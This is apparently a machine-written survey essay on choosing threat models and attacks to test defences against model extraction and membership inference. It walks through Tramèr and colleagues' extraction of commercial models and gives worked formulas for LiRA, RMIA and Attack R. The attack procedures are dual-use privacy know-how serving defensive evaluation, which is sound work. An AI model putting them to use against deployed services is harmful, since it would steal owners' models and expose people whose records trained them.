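# Choosing threat models and attack suites for testing defences against model extraction and membership inference

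## The two attacks and what a test of a defence can show

Many companies offer a machine-learning model as a service. Customers send inputs and receive predictions, while the model and its training data stay on the provider's computers. An attacker can use the predictions to build a copy of the model, which is called model extraction, or to infer whether a particular record was in the training data, which is called membership inference. Researchers have proposed many defences against both attacks. They test most of these defences by attacking them, so their conclusions depend on the attacker they assume and the attacks they run.

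Suppose a lender pays a small fee per query for a model that rates loan applications. To extract the model, the lender sends in several thousand invented applications, records the ratings and trains its own model on them. The lender then stops paying. The original is the target model and the copy is the substitute model. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) extracted models they had set up in their own accounts with the commercial services Amazon and BigML. They copied one Amazon model with 650 queries in 70 seconds and one BigML model with 4,013 queries in about 35 minutes. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input tested.

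The Amazon model was a logistic regression, which can be copied with simple algebra. Such a model takes *d* numbers, written **x**, and returns a confidence of 1/(1 + e^−(**w**·**x** + β)), where the weights **w** and the constant β are secret. Inverting the outer function turns each confidence into one linear equation in *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 random queries will almost always reveal the whole model. Large neural networks can rarely be copied this way, so attackers usually train a substitute on the model's outputs. Distilling a language model without its owner's permission is this kind of extraction.

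Extraction harms the model's owner, who loses query fees and perhaps more. A copy can leak information about the training data, and a criminal with a copy of a spam or fraud filter can test attempts in private until one gets through. The law may offer little help afterwards. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) point out in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* that models are protected as trade secrets and lose that protection once leaked.

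Membership inference harms the people whose records are in the training data. Suppose a hospital trains a model to recommend doses for patients with one disease. An insurer who has someone's clinical record and can establish that it was in the training data learns that this person has the disease. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) brought the attack to machine learning from genomic statistics, where it was already known. The attack works because models often behave differently on records they were trained on, typically giving more confident predictions. In the simplest version, the attacker computes the model's loss on a record, which measures how wrong the prediction is, and guesses "member" if the loss is below a threshold. Shokri and colleagues instead trained a classifier to detect the difference in behaviour. Against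 models of shopping behaviour, its median accuracy was 94% on Google's service and 74% on Amazon's, compared with 50% for random guessing. On hospital discharge records, it exceeded 70%.

### Kinds of defence

Owners can change the training, for example by adding regularisation, which discourages a model from memorising individual records. They can change the outputs by rounding the confidence scores, adding noise to them or returning only the top few classes. They can also watch for suspicious queries and cut off customers who seem to be copying the model. Finally, they can seek provable privacy, usually through differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much any one record can influence the result of training. The common method, DP-SGD, clips each record's contribution to a training step and adds noise.

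Differential privacy is the only defence that comes with a guarantee. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), notes that this guarantee limits membership inference but does not cover extraction, because differential privacy protects the training data and not the model. NIST also warns that determined attackers can get around query limits and detection. Changing the model's outputs has also had mixed results. When Tramèr and colleagues hid the confidence scores and returned only the predicted class, their attacks still produced copies that matched the original on more than 99% of inputs for several kinds of model, but needed up to 100 times as many queries. Whether that increase counts as protection depends on how many queries the attacker can make.

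### The threat model

A threat model settles such questions in advance. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. An extraction attacker's goal may be a copy that does the task well or one that reproduces the target's answers, including its mistakes. Knowledge can include the target's architecture, the kind of data it was trained on and how the defence works. Capabilities include the query budget, and *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) adds computing power and time.

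Carlini and colleagues argue that without these assumptions, a claim of security is often either impossible or trivial to refute, since someone who can tamper with the model's weights can defeat any defence. Researchers still often leave them out. Oliynyk and colleagues examined 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and found that only a minor fraction stated a threat model. They had to reconstruct it from the experiments for most of the rest, and some papers that did state one never tested it.

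Threat models differ most visibly in the attacker's access to the model. With black-box access, the attacker sends inputs and sees only outputs, typically a confidence score for each class. With the narrower label-only access, the attacker sees only the predicted class. With white-box access, the attacker can read the model's parameters. NIST uses "gray-box" for anything in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical and white-box attacks mainly as a way to test a system against the worst case.

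A defence that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box one, but the reverse does not hold. Testers still have to stay within the stated threat model. If a company promises protection against label-only attackers, an attack that uses the model's parameters may be worth publishing, but it does not refute the promise.

### Reading the result of a test

Someone who proposes a defence claims that no attack within the threat model works. As Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) explain in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, one working attack is enough to break a defence, while its designers must show that none can succeed. A successful attack shows that the true risk is at least what the attack achieved. A failed attack does not set an upper limit on the risk, since the attack may simply have been weak.

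For differential privacy this logic has an exact form. The guarantee has two parameters, ε and δ, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy and δ is a small allowance for failure. Every membership attack must then satisfy

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ,

where TPR is the share of members that the attack identifies and FPR the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) turns the inequality round to audit software, so that an attack's measured success gives a lower bound on ε. Suppose an attack identifies 20% of members while flagging 1% of non-members, and δ is negligible. Then ε is at least ln(20), or about 3, and a developer who advertised ε = 1 has made a mistake somewhere (leaving sampling error aside). If the attack flags 1% of both groups, the bound is ln(1) = 0, which is no information at all. The two rates here describe repeated training runs with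 and without the same record. They are not averages over a crowd of different people.

Attacks can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the defence. *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* (2025) proves that in some simple settings any successful attack needs many more samples from the population than the model was trained on. A tester with too few samples would see the attack fail, even though an attacker with more might succeed. Testers may also choose an attack for convenience. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) measures membership risk with the older attack of Shokri and colleagues because an AI agent can run it from a command line, and acknowledges that the true risk may be higher than this attack shows.

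A defence should be judged by the strongest attack in the suite. Suppose three attacks on a defended model guess membership with 51%, 52% and 68% accuracy, on a test set that is half members and half non-members. The defence should be scored at 68%, because an attacker can use the best method available. The average, 57%, understates that risk, and adding ten more attacks at 51% would lower it to about 52% without making anyone in the data safer. On 1,000 test records, pure guessing has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 51% and 52% are consistent with guessing, but 68% is far too high to be explained by chance. Even 68% is only a lower bound on the risk, since a fourth attack might do better.

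Most of the fourth attack's history is in research on adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. Defences there passed fixed tests, in which their designers ran standard attacks, and then failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018. Seven owed their apparent strength to spoiling the gradient, the signal that standard attacks follow towards a harmful alteration, without removing the harmful alterations themselves. Attacks that recovered a usable signal broke six of these completely and one partly. Carlini and colleagues then restated Kerckhoffs' principle, from cryptography, for machine learning, saying that designers should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. They saw no justification for studying an attacker who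 is unaware of it. Designers tested almost no defences against adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third in 2018, and nearly all by the time Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues published *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), who still circumvented all thirteen defences they selected. Designers had often reused an adaptive attack built for an earlier defence, but no single strategy would have broken all thirteen.

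The rule allows some secrets. Carlini and colleagues accept those that the defender can easily replace and the attacker cannot work out from queries. For example, a service may add fresh random noise to each answer and keep the noise values secret, provided the test assumes that the attacker knows their distribution. A single fixed offset added to every answer would not qualify, because an attacker could calculate it by comparing the answers received with those expected.

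Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, applied the rule to membership inference. They retested five defences with adapted attacks aimed at the most exposed records, and found about ten times as much leakage as the original evaluations had indicated. Because they changed both the attacks and the records tested, the tenfold difference does not measure the effect of adaptation alone.

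### Worst case or realistic estimate

The attacker always knows the defence. What else the attacker should be given depends on the purpose of the test. Two common purposes are to audit how bad the leakage could be and to estimate what a plausible attacker would achieve with the data, money and time they are likely to have. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) describes auditors who give the attacker the original dataset and the best possible decision threshold, which few real intruders would have. For extraction, an auditor might provide the target model's training data, while someone estimating realistic risk would consider what the queries cost and whether the attacker could find similar data.

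The choice affects how accurate an attack appears. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, ran the same attacks on an image classifier in both ways. In "audit mode" they tuned each attack using the true membership labels, while in "attack mode" the attacker had to tune it on models trained on separate data. The accuracy of LiRA, an attack that compares a record's score with scores from models trained with and without that record, dropped from 74.15% in audit mode to 67.45% in attack mode. A simpler attack based on the target's confidence dropped less, from 81.90% to 80.30%, and a third did not change. How far a worst-case figure overstates the realistic one therefore depends on the attack as well as the model. The extra information did not always help. On a model trained with DP-SGD, LiRA scored 50.03%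 in audit mode and 54.17% in attack mode. An audit gives the attacker the most information, but its result can still understate what an attacker could achieve.

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, argue for judging attacks under realistic conditions. They note that European data protection law assesses risk by the means "reasonably likely" to be used. They asked whether published attacks work on models that do not overfit and are accurate enough to deploy, whether the attacks' positive guesses are reliable when members are rare, and whether the attacks require a reasonable amount of resources. None of the 13 attacks they reviewed met all four conditions at once. They conclude that worst-case results lead model owners to adopt defences that reduce accuracy for little benefit, and in medicine even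 a one-point loss can matter.

The objection is a fair one against anyone who presents an audit score as a forecast. But the review's verdict depends on its cut-offs. Jebreel and colleagues rate an attack as high-cost if it trains two or more additional models, whatever their size. One attack on a classifier of handwritten digits failed only on this condition because it needed 50 additional models, though models that small take little compute to train. They also accept that where a whole dataset comes from a sensitive setting, such as an addiction treatment programme, revealing membership alone can violate someone's privacy.

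If a defence withstands an audit with strong, adapted attacks, that is good evidence that it will also withstand weaker ones. A defence that fails the audit may still be adequate against the attackers its owner expects, but the owner then has to say who they are and test the defence against them.

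## What a membership inference attacker is assumed to know

Researchers usually define membership inference as a game. A challenger trains a model on data drawn from a population, then tosses a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training data or another record from the same population. The attacker queries the model and guesses whether the record was in the training data. These rules are already generous to the attacker, who, in the version that Jebreel and colleagues use, receives the complete record with its correct label and may also be able to draw more data from the population. Published attacks differ in what else they need, so a tester has to decide which advantages to grant.

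### What each assumption gives the attacker

If the model returns confidence scores, an attacker who knows a record's correct label can compute the loss, which many attacks depend on. If it returns only the predicted class, the simplest attack is to guess "member" whenever the prediction is right. This works well against models that overfit, meaning they are much more accurate on their training data than on new data, but badly against others. Researchers have also built stronger label-only attacks. A service cannot stop these attacks by withholding its scores, as Dionysiou and Athanasopoulos point out in *SoK* (2023), a review combined with new experiments.

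Access to the model's parameters helps an attacker less than one might expect. Sablayrolles and colleagues showed in theory that the best possible attack needs only the loss. But Nasr and colleagues found that white-box attacks worked on accurate image classifiers that generalised well, so anyone testing a model with published parameters should include at least one such attack.

In their review, Dionysiou and Athanasopoulos found that every black-box attack with moderate or high success against models that generalise well required the record's correct label. In medicine, that label may be the diagnosis the attacker hopes to learn. *Membership Inference Attack with Partial Features* (2025) assumes that the attacker knows only some of the record's features and wants to find out whether that combination occurs in the training data. This is more realistic than assuming the attacker knows the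 whole record, but the paper also assumes, less realistically, that the attacker can read the model's parameters and gradients and sample complete records from the training distribution.

Attackers use data from the target's training distribution to learn how models behave on members and non-members, usually by training shadow models. If their data differ from the target's, they misjudge how confident the target would normally be on a record outside its training set, and wrongly flag more non-members as members. Tests of LiRA have given the attacker a further advantage, because the shadow models' training sets partly overlapped with the target's.

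An attacker who knows the target's architecture and training recipe can build shadow models that resemble it. Shokri and colleagues assumed this knowledge, but Salem and colleagues later succeeded against overfitted models using shadow models of a different design. Liu and colleagues' attack distils the target into a substitute model and records how the substitute's loss on the candidate record changes during training. Dionysiou and Athanasopoulos rate this attack's success as high when the attacker has confidence scores, data from the training distribution and the target's architecture, and as moderate when any one of the three is missing.

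Finally, computing power lets the attacker train shadow models, which provide a separate baseline for each record. Some records are so easy that any model predicts them confidently, and a single threshold for all records will misclassify them as members. The number of shadow models can determine whether an attack works. LiRA normally uses between 32 and 256. With only two, it did little better than guessing in the tests reported with RMIA, a rival attack that needs less computation. But computing power helps only if the attack uses it well. NIST notes that the shadow-model attack of Shokri and colleagues, despite the computation it needs, is about as precise as a simple loss threshold when few false positives are allowed.

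### Granting everything or only what is plausible

A defence that withstands an attacker with all of these advantages should also withstand many weaker attackers, and the tester does not have to predict which data will leak or how cheap computing will become. This reasoning holds only if the attack makes good use of those advantages.

Jebreel and colleagues object that inflated estimates of risk lead model owners to give up accuracy for little benefit. By contrast, *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* describes membership inference in clinical settings as a serious threat. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) takes a middle position. Its attacker can train shadow models but must use them to set every threshold, and at most 10% of the candidates are members.

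### Five conditions for a realistic threat

Jebreel and colleagues turned the realistic view into five conditions, and they regard an attack as a genuine threat only if it meets all five. They applied these conditions to 13 attacks on classifiers, covering 61 combinations of attack and dataset that the original researchers had tested.

| Condition | Threshold | What met it |
|---|---|---|
| Potential to disclose something sensitive | The training data cover a whole population, no two records match on what the attacker knows but differ in the confidential attribute, and the attacker's prior knowledge is plausible | No dataset covered a whole population |
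| Model not overfitted | Accuracy on training data exceeds accuracy on test data by at most 10 percentage points | 10 of the 37 combinations with enough information |
| Competitive model | Test accuracy within 5% of the best published model | 12 of the 50 with enough information |
| Reliable inference | Some members found with almost no false alarms, and at least 95% precision when 10% of candidates are members | 16 of 61 |
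| Feasible cost | At most one additional model, and no expensive method of inference | 5 of 13 attacks |

The third count, 12, is slightly too high. The review defines the 5% margin relative to the best model's accuracy, and by the accuracies it lists, only nine combinations fall within that margin. The count of 12 fits a fixed margin of five percentage points instead. Seven combinations meet both the second and third conditions with either margin, and all seven involve small or simple datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), census records (Adult) and tumour measurements.

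LiRA gave reliable inferences on four of its five datasets. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, it identified 11.2% of members while wrongly flagging 0.001% of non-members. The target model was heavily overfitted, with 100% accuracy on its training data and only 60% on test data. On the easier CIFAR-10, the gap was exactly 10 points, which is just acceptable, but the model's 90% test accuracy was well below the record of 99.5%. LiRA therefore met the conditions on overfitting and reliability on CIFAR-10 but failed those on competitiveness and resource use. RMIA met and failed the same conditions on that dataset. It needs only one to four additional models, but Jebreel and colleagues rate its resource use as high because of both those models and its many queries.

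Most older attacks failed because they were unreliable. Shokri and colleagues' attack reached 97% precision on CIFAR-100 when half the candidates were members, but its precision falls to 78% when only a tenth are. Long and colleagues' attack on MNIST failed only because it required too many resources, but it found just one member.

The second and third conditions concern the models that researchers chose to attack. LiRA's success against a heavily overfitted classifier does not show how well it would do against a better one. Most failures on these two conditions therefore show only that researchers have not demonstrated a realistic threat, not that none exists. The cost condition is also debatable, because an attacker can often reuse the same shadow models for thousands of candidates. A cost that seems absurd for attacking one person may be modest when spread across all the candidates.

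### Does disclosure require exhaustive data?

The argument for the first condition concerns how certain the attacker can be. Suppose an attacker knows someone's age, sex and postcode, and learns that a matching record was in the training data. If the data cover only part of the population, the record may belong to somebody else who matches, and the person can plausibly deny being included. If the data cover everyone, there is no such doubt, but the attacker already knew that the person was included. Jebreel and colleagues conclude that membership inference can reveal a confidential attribute with certainty only when membership is already known.

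This is right when the attacker's knowledge fits several people, as in the attack with partial features, where a positive answer concerns a combination of features and not a particular person. In the standard game, however, the attacker holds the whole record. A detailed medical record may fit only one person in a country, and if so, its uniqueness removes the doubt whether the training data cover 1% of the country or all of it.

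Whether membership in exhaustive data is trivial depends on the population considered. A model trained on every patient of an HIV clinic has exhaustive data for that clinic's patients, but an employer who does not know who attends the clinic would still learn a great deal from one correct positive answer. Jebreel and colleagues recognise that membership can be sensitive in this way, but their condition makes no exception for it. If exhaustive data always make membership trivial, no attack worth running could satisfy the condition. This does not affect their overall verdict on the attacks, which they base on the other four conditions.

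An attacker also does not always need certainty. An insurer might act on a strong suspicion, and the review itself accepts that uncertain inferences can provide leads to investigate.

### The exposed individual

A broader objection to the realistic view is that privacy belongs to individuals, so a low average risk does not help someone whose own record is exposed. Leino and Fredrikson argued that confidently identifying even one training record can reasonably be called a privacy violation. In line with this view, Long and colleagues attacked only outliers, records unlike their neighbours, which tend to have an unusual influence on the model. They found one vulnerable record in MNIST and seven in Adult. A model's owner could dismiss the exposure of one handwritten digit, but not the exposure of one patient's record.

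Jebreel and colleagues reply that attacks often flag different records when the same model is retrained from a different random start, which makes any single accusation less credible. That is a fair warning about evidence from one run, but customers query one particular model, and a person it exposes is still exposed even if another run might have exposed someone else. Testers should therefore attack the model that the owner will release, and preferably several retrained versions as well.

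The experiments of Dionysiou and Athanasopoulos show how little we can conclude from average attack accuracy. They attacked image classifiers that generalise well, including a VGG-11 model that was 100% accurate on its CIFAR-10 training data and 92.39% on test data. Their first attacker sorted the model's confidence scores into two clusters and was right 53.6% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. The second had a large set of records with their true membership status, as if from a data breach, and trained a small neural network on them. Its average accuracy never exceeded 55.43%, and more leaked records did not help. Deeper models were no more vulnerable than shallow ones. The choice of regularisation made little difference as long as the gap between training and test accuracy stayed small.

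These attackers were given true membership labels, but this was not a worst-case test because they did not know the correct class of the records and so could not compute the loss. According to the same review, successful black-box attacks on such models had needed that information. An attacker who knew the correct class could have guessed "member" for every correctly classified image and been right about 53.8% of the time on VGG-11, nearly matching the attacker with leaked membership labels. Dionysiou and Athanasopoulos did not run LiRA, and they left the search for especially vulnerable records to future work. Their results are good evidence that indiscriminate attacks with simple tools do poorly against models that generalise well, but provide little evidence about the risk to the most exposed people in the data.

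### What official texts ask of a test

Both sides can find support in data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous information. Under its Recital 26, deciding whether someone is identifiable means considering "all the means reasonably likely to be used", judged by objective factors such as cost, time and available technology. Jebreel and colleagues base their cost condition on this recital, but it sets no limit on shadow models or queries.

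The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), applied the recital to AI models. It advises national regulators to accept a model as anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining personal data from it, by extraction or through queries, is "insignificant for any data subject". Under that wording, the risk to the most exposed individual matters more than the average risk. The Board includes probabilistic extraction, which is hard to reconcile with a demand for unequivocal disclosure, and it says that membership inference may be possible in realistic scenarios. Failing this test does not in itself make a model unlawful, but the model remains subject to the GDPR and its owner needs a legal basis for using the data.

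The opinion also advises regulators to consider direct access to the model as well as queries, and access the owner did not intend. They may expect different levels of testing for a public model and one that only employees can use. Passing tests against well-known, state-of-the-art attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. Ideally, the owner's records should include the threat model, the test results, and who tested the model, when, how and how thoroughly.

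The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, likewise tells developers to consider the means reasonably likely to be used and to keep up with new attacks. It warns that models can be vulnerable even when not overfitted, which is a reason not to treat a small accuracy gap as proof of safety. It considers membership less revealing when the training data come from the general population than from, say, patients with dementia. In its audit toolkit, *Information security and integrity*, it asks organisations to carry out threat modelling and have measures against membership inference.

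For anonymisation in general, the ICO also uses a "motivated intruder" test. The law firm Boyes Turner describes this intruder as reasonably competent, with access to resources such as the internet, and willing to question people who know the individual. Another law firm, Taylor Wessing, stresses that organisations need not eliminate every hypothetical chance of identification. A tester could use the motivated intruder to decide what an attacker might know about a candidate record, but would still have to decide how many shadow models the intruder can train.

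NIST describes white-box, black-box and label-only attackers but does not say which one an organisation must resist, as it deliberately leaves such risk decisions aside. It recommends attacking models trained with differential privacy as well as calculating their theoretical guarantee, partly because the guarantees used in practice can be very loose. For example, the 2020 US census release used ε = 19.61. With a negligible δ, that guarantee places no limit on the share of members an attack can identify if it wrongly flags more than about three in a billion non-members.

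None of these texts specifies a complete attacker, but they tie the assumptions to how the owner releases the model. If only employees can query it, a tester may have good reason to assume that the attacker has limited access. If the owner publishes the parameters, anyone can attack the model in private for as long as they like. The EDPB notes that a public model faces an unknown number of people with an unknown range of methods, so the realistic attacker is close to the worst case.

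## The membership inference attacks treated as strongest

If the attacker is given confidence scores, the record's correct label, and enough data and computing power to train comparison models, most researchers would run the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA). *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) describes LiRA as the main benchmark for newer methods. Testers with less time or computing power still use the several simpler attacks that LiRA builds on.

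### From a single threshold to one for each record

Shokri and colleagues' attack trains a classifier on the outputs of shadow models. The attacker knows which records each shadow model was trained on, so they can label each output as coming from a member or a non-member. The classifier then takes a candidate record's class and the target model's confidence scores for that record, and predicts whether the target was trained on it.

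Yeom and colleagues (2018) replaced Shokri and colleagues' shadow models and attack classifier with a single loss threshold. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) re-ran earlier attacks on the same models and found that these two performed about equally well on average. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, the loss threshold was right 59.4% of the time and Shokri and colleagues' attack 59.6%.

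Neither attack can reliably identify members. Carlini and colleagues looked at the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the loss attack ranks as most likely to be members, and found that only 48% were. The 1% with the highest loss were all non-members. A low loss often means only that an image is easy. Because a few confident identifications can do more harm than many weak guesses, Carlini and colleagues compared attacks by TPR at low FPR. At an FPR of 0.1%, the loss attack found none of the members and Shokri and colleagues' attack found 0.3%.

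Song and Mittal (2021) accounted for some classes being harder than others by using shadow models to learn which scores are typical for members and non-members of each class. Their attack also replaces the loss with a modified entropy, which measures how spread out the confidence scores are but uses the correct label to distinguish confident mistakes from confident correct predictions. In the same comparison, it found 0.1% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, which is no better than guessing. A threshold for each class does not separate the easy records in that class from the hard ones.

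Attacks improved most when they were calibrated for each record. Long and colleagues, in *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models* (2018), tested whether the target's prediction on a record differed from the predictions of reference models (also called shadow models) not trained on it. Sablayrolles and colleagues (2019) set each record's threshold halfway between its average loss in models trained with it and its average loss in models trained without it. Watson and colleagues (2022) used only the average from models trained without the record, which takes less compute.

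At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack of Sablayrolles and colleagues found 1.7% of members and that of Watson and colleagues found 1.3%. The Sablayrolles attack had an average accuracy of only 56.3%, lower than that of the plain loss threshold. Ranking by average accuracy would therefore have favoured the loss threshold, even though it could not confidently identify any members.

### LiRA

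LiRA also compares each record's score with the scores that shadow models give the same record, but it uses both the mean and the spread of those scores. The online version has five steps.

1. The attacker trains shadow models on random samples of data, half of them with the candidate record and half without it.
2. For each shadow model, the attacker takes the confidence *p* in the record's correct class and converts it to φ = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), using the natural logarithm.
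3. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the scores from models trained with the record and another to the scores from models trained without it.
4. The attacker queries the target, converts its confidence in the same way, and divides the height of the first curve at that score by the height of the second.
5. If this ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, the attacker guesses "member".

Suppose the target's confidence is 0.97, so that φ is about 3.5. Shadow models trained with the record have a mean score of 4, those trained without it have a mean of 1, and both sets have a standard deviation of 1. The ratio is then

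e^(−(3.5 − 4)²/2) / e^(−(3.5 − 1)²/2) = e³,

or about 20. The target's score is about 20 times as likely if the record was in the training data. Now take an easier record, for which models trained without it have a mean score of 3.5. The same confidence of 0.97 gives a ratio of about 0.9, which is very slight evidence against membership. The loss attack would treat the two records identically.

The conversion in step 2 is needed because confidences bunch up near 0 and 1 and do not follow a normal curve. Fitting a normal curve lets the attacker estimate rare events from a limited number of models. Carlini and colleagues measured what each part contributes on CIFAR-10, at an FPR of 0.1%. The attack found 1.7% of members with thresholds for each record, 1.9% after also converting the scores, and 5.6% after also fitting normal curves. It found 8.4% when it also queried the models on flipped and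 shifted copies of each image, which the target had seen in training.

In theory, a likelihood ratio gives the best possible test at any chosen false positive rate. That result applies to the probability of the whole trained model, which nobody can calculate. LiRA uses the probability of one score instead, so a better attack than LiRA is possible.

Online LiRA requires shadow models trained on the candidates. One set can serve a whole batch if each candidate appears in half of the training samples, but a new batch requires new models. The offline form avoids this by using only models trained without the record. It asks how unusual the target's score would be for a non-member:

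Λ = 1 − Pr[Z > φ],

where Z follows the normal distribution fitted to those models. In the example, Λ is about 0.994, meaning that about 0.6% of models trained without the record would be at least as confident. An attacker who tolerates false alarms only 0.1% of the time would not flag it.

The offline form cannot show whether the score is typical of a member. If models trained on the record usually scored 9, a score of 3.5 would be unusual for a non-member but far more unusual for a member. Carlini and colleagues found that this limitation made little difference on CIFAR-10, where the offline form found 7.1% of members and the online form found 8.4%. They also tested whether LiRA benefited from overlap between the shadow models' training data and the target's. On CINIC-10, a larger collection of similar images, separate data worked just as well, although the attack was less successful with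 data from a different source.

### Attack R

In *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, Ye, Maddi and colleagues (2021) developed a similar attack, Attack R, that does not use the normal curve. The attacker trains reference models without the candidate record and lists their losses on it. For an FPR of 5% with 100 reference models, the attacker sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest loss and guesses "member" if the target's loss is at or below it.

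This lets the attacker set the FPR for each record in advance, provided the reference models resemble the target. *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference* (2026) points out that LiRA's usual evaluation applies one threshold to all records and so controls the FPR only across the whole group. Ye and colleagues add that evaluators often try every possible threshold and report the results, but a real attacker must choose one.

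Attack R's counting is too coarse to target very low FPRs directly. With 256 reference models, the lowest it can target is 1 in 256, or about 0.4%. Ye and colleagues smooth the list of losses to estimate lower rates, and they reported a higher AUC than LiRA with a comparable TPR at low FPR. (The AUC is the chance that an attack scores a random member above a random non-member.) *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2023) confirmed the higher AUC only against LiRA's offline form. On CIFAR-10, Attack R had an AUC of 64%, compared with 55% for offline LiRA and 72% for online LiRA.

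### RMIA

The Robust Membership Inference Attack, or RMIA, adds a comparison with other records. Zarifzadeh and colleagues designed it for attackers who can train only a few reference models.

The attacker first divides the target's confidence in the correct class of record *x*, written Pr(*x*|θ), by the average confidence of the reference models, Pr(*x*). A result above 1 means that the target fits the record better than similar models do. The attacker then does the same for many other records *z* from the population and calculates

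LR(*x*, *z*) = [Pr(*x*|θ)/Pr(*x*)] / [Pr(*z*|θ)/Pr(*z*)].

The membership score is the share of these records for which the ratio is at least γ, where γ ≥ 1. The attacker guesses "member" if the score is at least a threshold β. With γ = 1, the expected FPR is 1 − β, so an attacker who accepts a 1% FPR would set β to 0.99.

Ideally, half of the reference models behind Pr(*x*) would have been trained on *x*. The offline form has only models trained without it, so it adjusts their average confidence upwards:

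Pr(*x*) ≈ ½[(1 + *a*) × Pr_out(*x*) + (1 − *a*)].

Here Pr_out(*x*) is the average over models trained without *x*, and *a* is a setting between 0 and 1. Suppose the target's confidence in the candidate is again 0.97, the reference models average 0.70 and *a* is 0.3. Then Pr(*x*) is about 0.81 and the first ratio is 1.20. If the target's confidence in another record is 0.90 and the reference average is 0.88, that record's ratio is 1.02, and the candidate beats it because 1.20/1.02 is about 1.18. An easy candidate, on which the reference models average 0.97, would lose the same comparison because its first ratio would be only 0.99.

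RMIA needs fewer models than LiRA because it estimates only an average for each record, while LiRA also estimates a spread. RMIA then compares the record's ratio with those of other records to judge whether it is large enough to be meaningful. *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* (2024) likewise attributes RMIA's strength with few models to this comparison. In Zarifzadeh and colleagues' tests, about 2,500 comparison records worked nearly as well as 25,000. By default, however, they used the target's actual non-members for comparison, which an outsider could not identify with certainty.

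A tester would gain nothing by adding the BASE attack to a suite that already includes RMIA with γ = 1. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025), which introduced BASE, proves that the two attacks rank records identically. BASE takes less compute, so it could replace RMIA.

### How the attacks compare

Pollock, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods*, compared the attacks, none of which they had designed, on a CIFAR-10 classifier with about 91% test accuracy. Their own method helps developers find exposed records using the losses logged during training.

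| Attack | Shadow models | AUC | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA (online) | 256 | 0.74 | 9.7% |
| LiRA (online) | 64 | 0.73 | 6.6% |
| LiRA (online) | 16 | 0.69 | 4.6% |
| RMIA | 256 | 0.69 | 5.0% |
| RMIA | 64 | 0.69 | 5.2% |
| RMIA | 16 | 0.67 | 4.5% |
| RMIA | 2 | 0.65 | 2.6% |
| Attack R | 128 | 0.66 | 4.2% |
| Attack R | 32 | 0.66 | 0.0% |
| Loss threshold | 0 | 0.61 | 0.0% |

LiRA found almost twice as many members as RMIA with 256 shadow models, but the two were level with 16. The loss attack was near chance at low FPR, despite a respectable AUC of 0.61. At an FPR of 0.1%, LiRA identified about 93% of the training records that at least one of LiRA, RMIA and Attack R identified. The remaining 7% are a reason to run all three attacks, especially since they can share the same shadow models.

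Zarifzadeh and colleagues got a different result with nearly the same kind of classifier. With 254 reference models, online RMIA had an AUC of 72.3% and online LiRA 72.0%. At an FPR of 0.01%, RMIA found 4.3% of members and LiRA 3.4%, a difference about as large as the variation between target models. On CIFAR-100, LiRA's AUC was slightly higher.

Unequal numbers of queries may explain part of the disagreement and part of LiRA's lead in the table. Pollock and colleagues gave LiRA a second query on a mirrored copy of each image, and mention no such query for RMIA. Zarifzadeh and colleagues measured an AUC of 72% for RMIA in their main comparison and 69% without queries on altered copies, which matches Pollock and colleagues' result. Carlini and colleagues found that adding a mirrored query raised LiRA's TPR from 5.6% to 7.5%.

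The evidence for RMIA is much clearer when the attacker has only a few reference models. With one reference model, RMIA found 1.2% of CIFAR-10 members at an FPR of 0.01%, while offline LiRA found 0.5% and Attack R 0.07%. With four, offline RMIA found 2.9%, about twice as many as online LiRA, even though the attacker using LiRA could train half of the models on the candidates. On the much larger ImageNet, with four reference models, RMIA found 0.45% of members and online LiRA 0.01%.

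RMIA also performed better when the attacker's assumptions were wrong. Zarifzadeh and colleagues trained the reference models on CINIC-10 instead of the target's CIFAR-10, as an attacker using ready-made models might do, and RMIA still performed best. When they tested non-members from a different source than the training data, offline LiRA did little better than guessing, even with 127 reference models.

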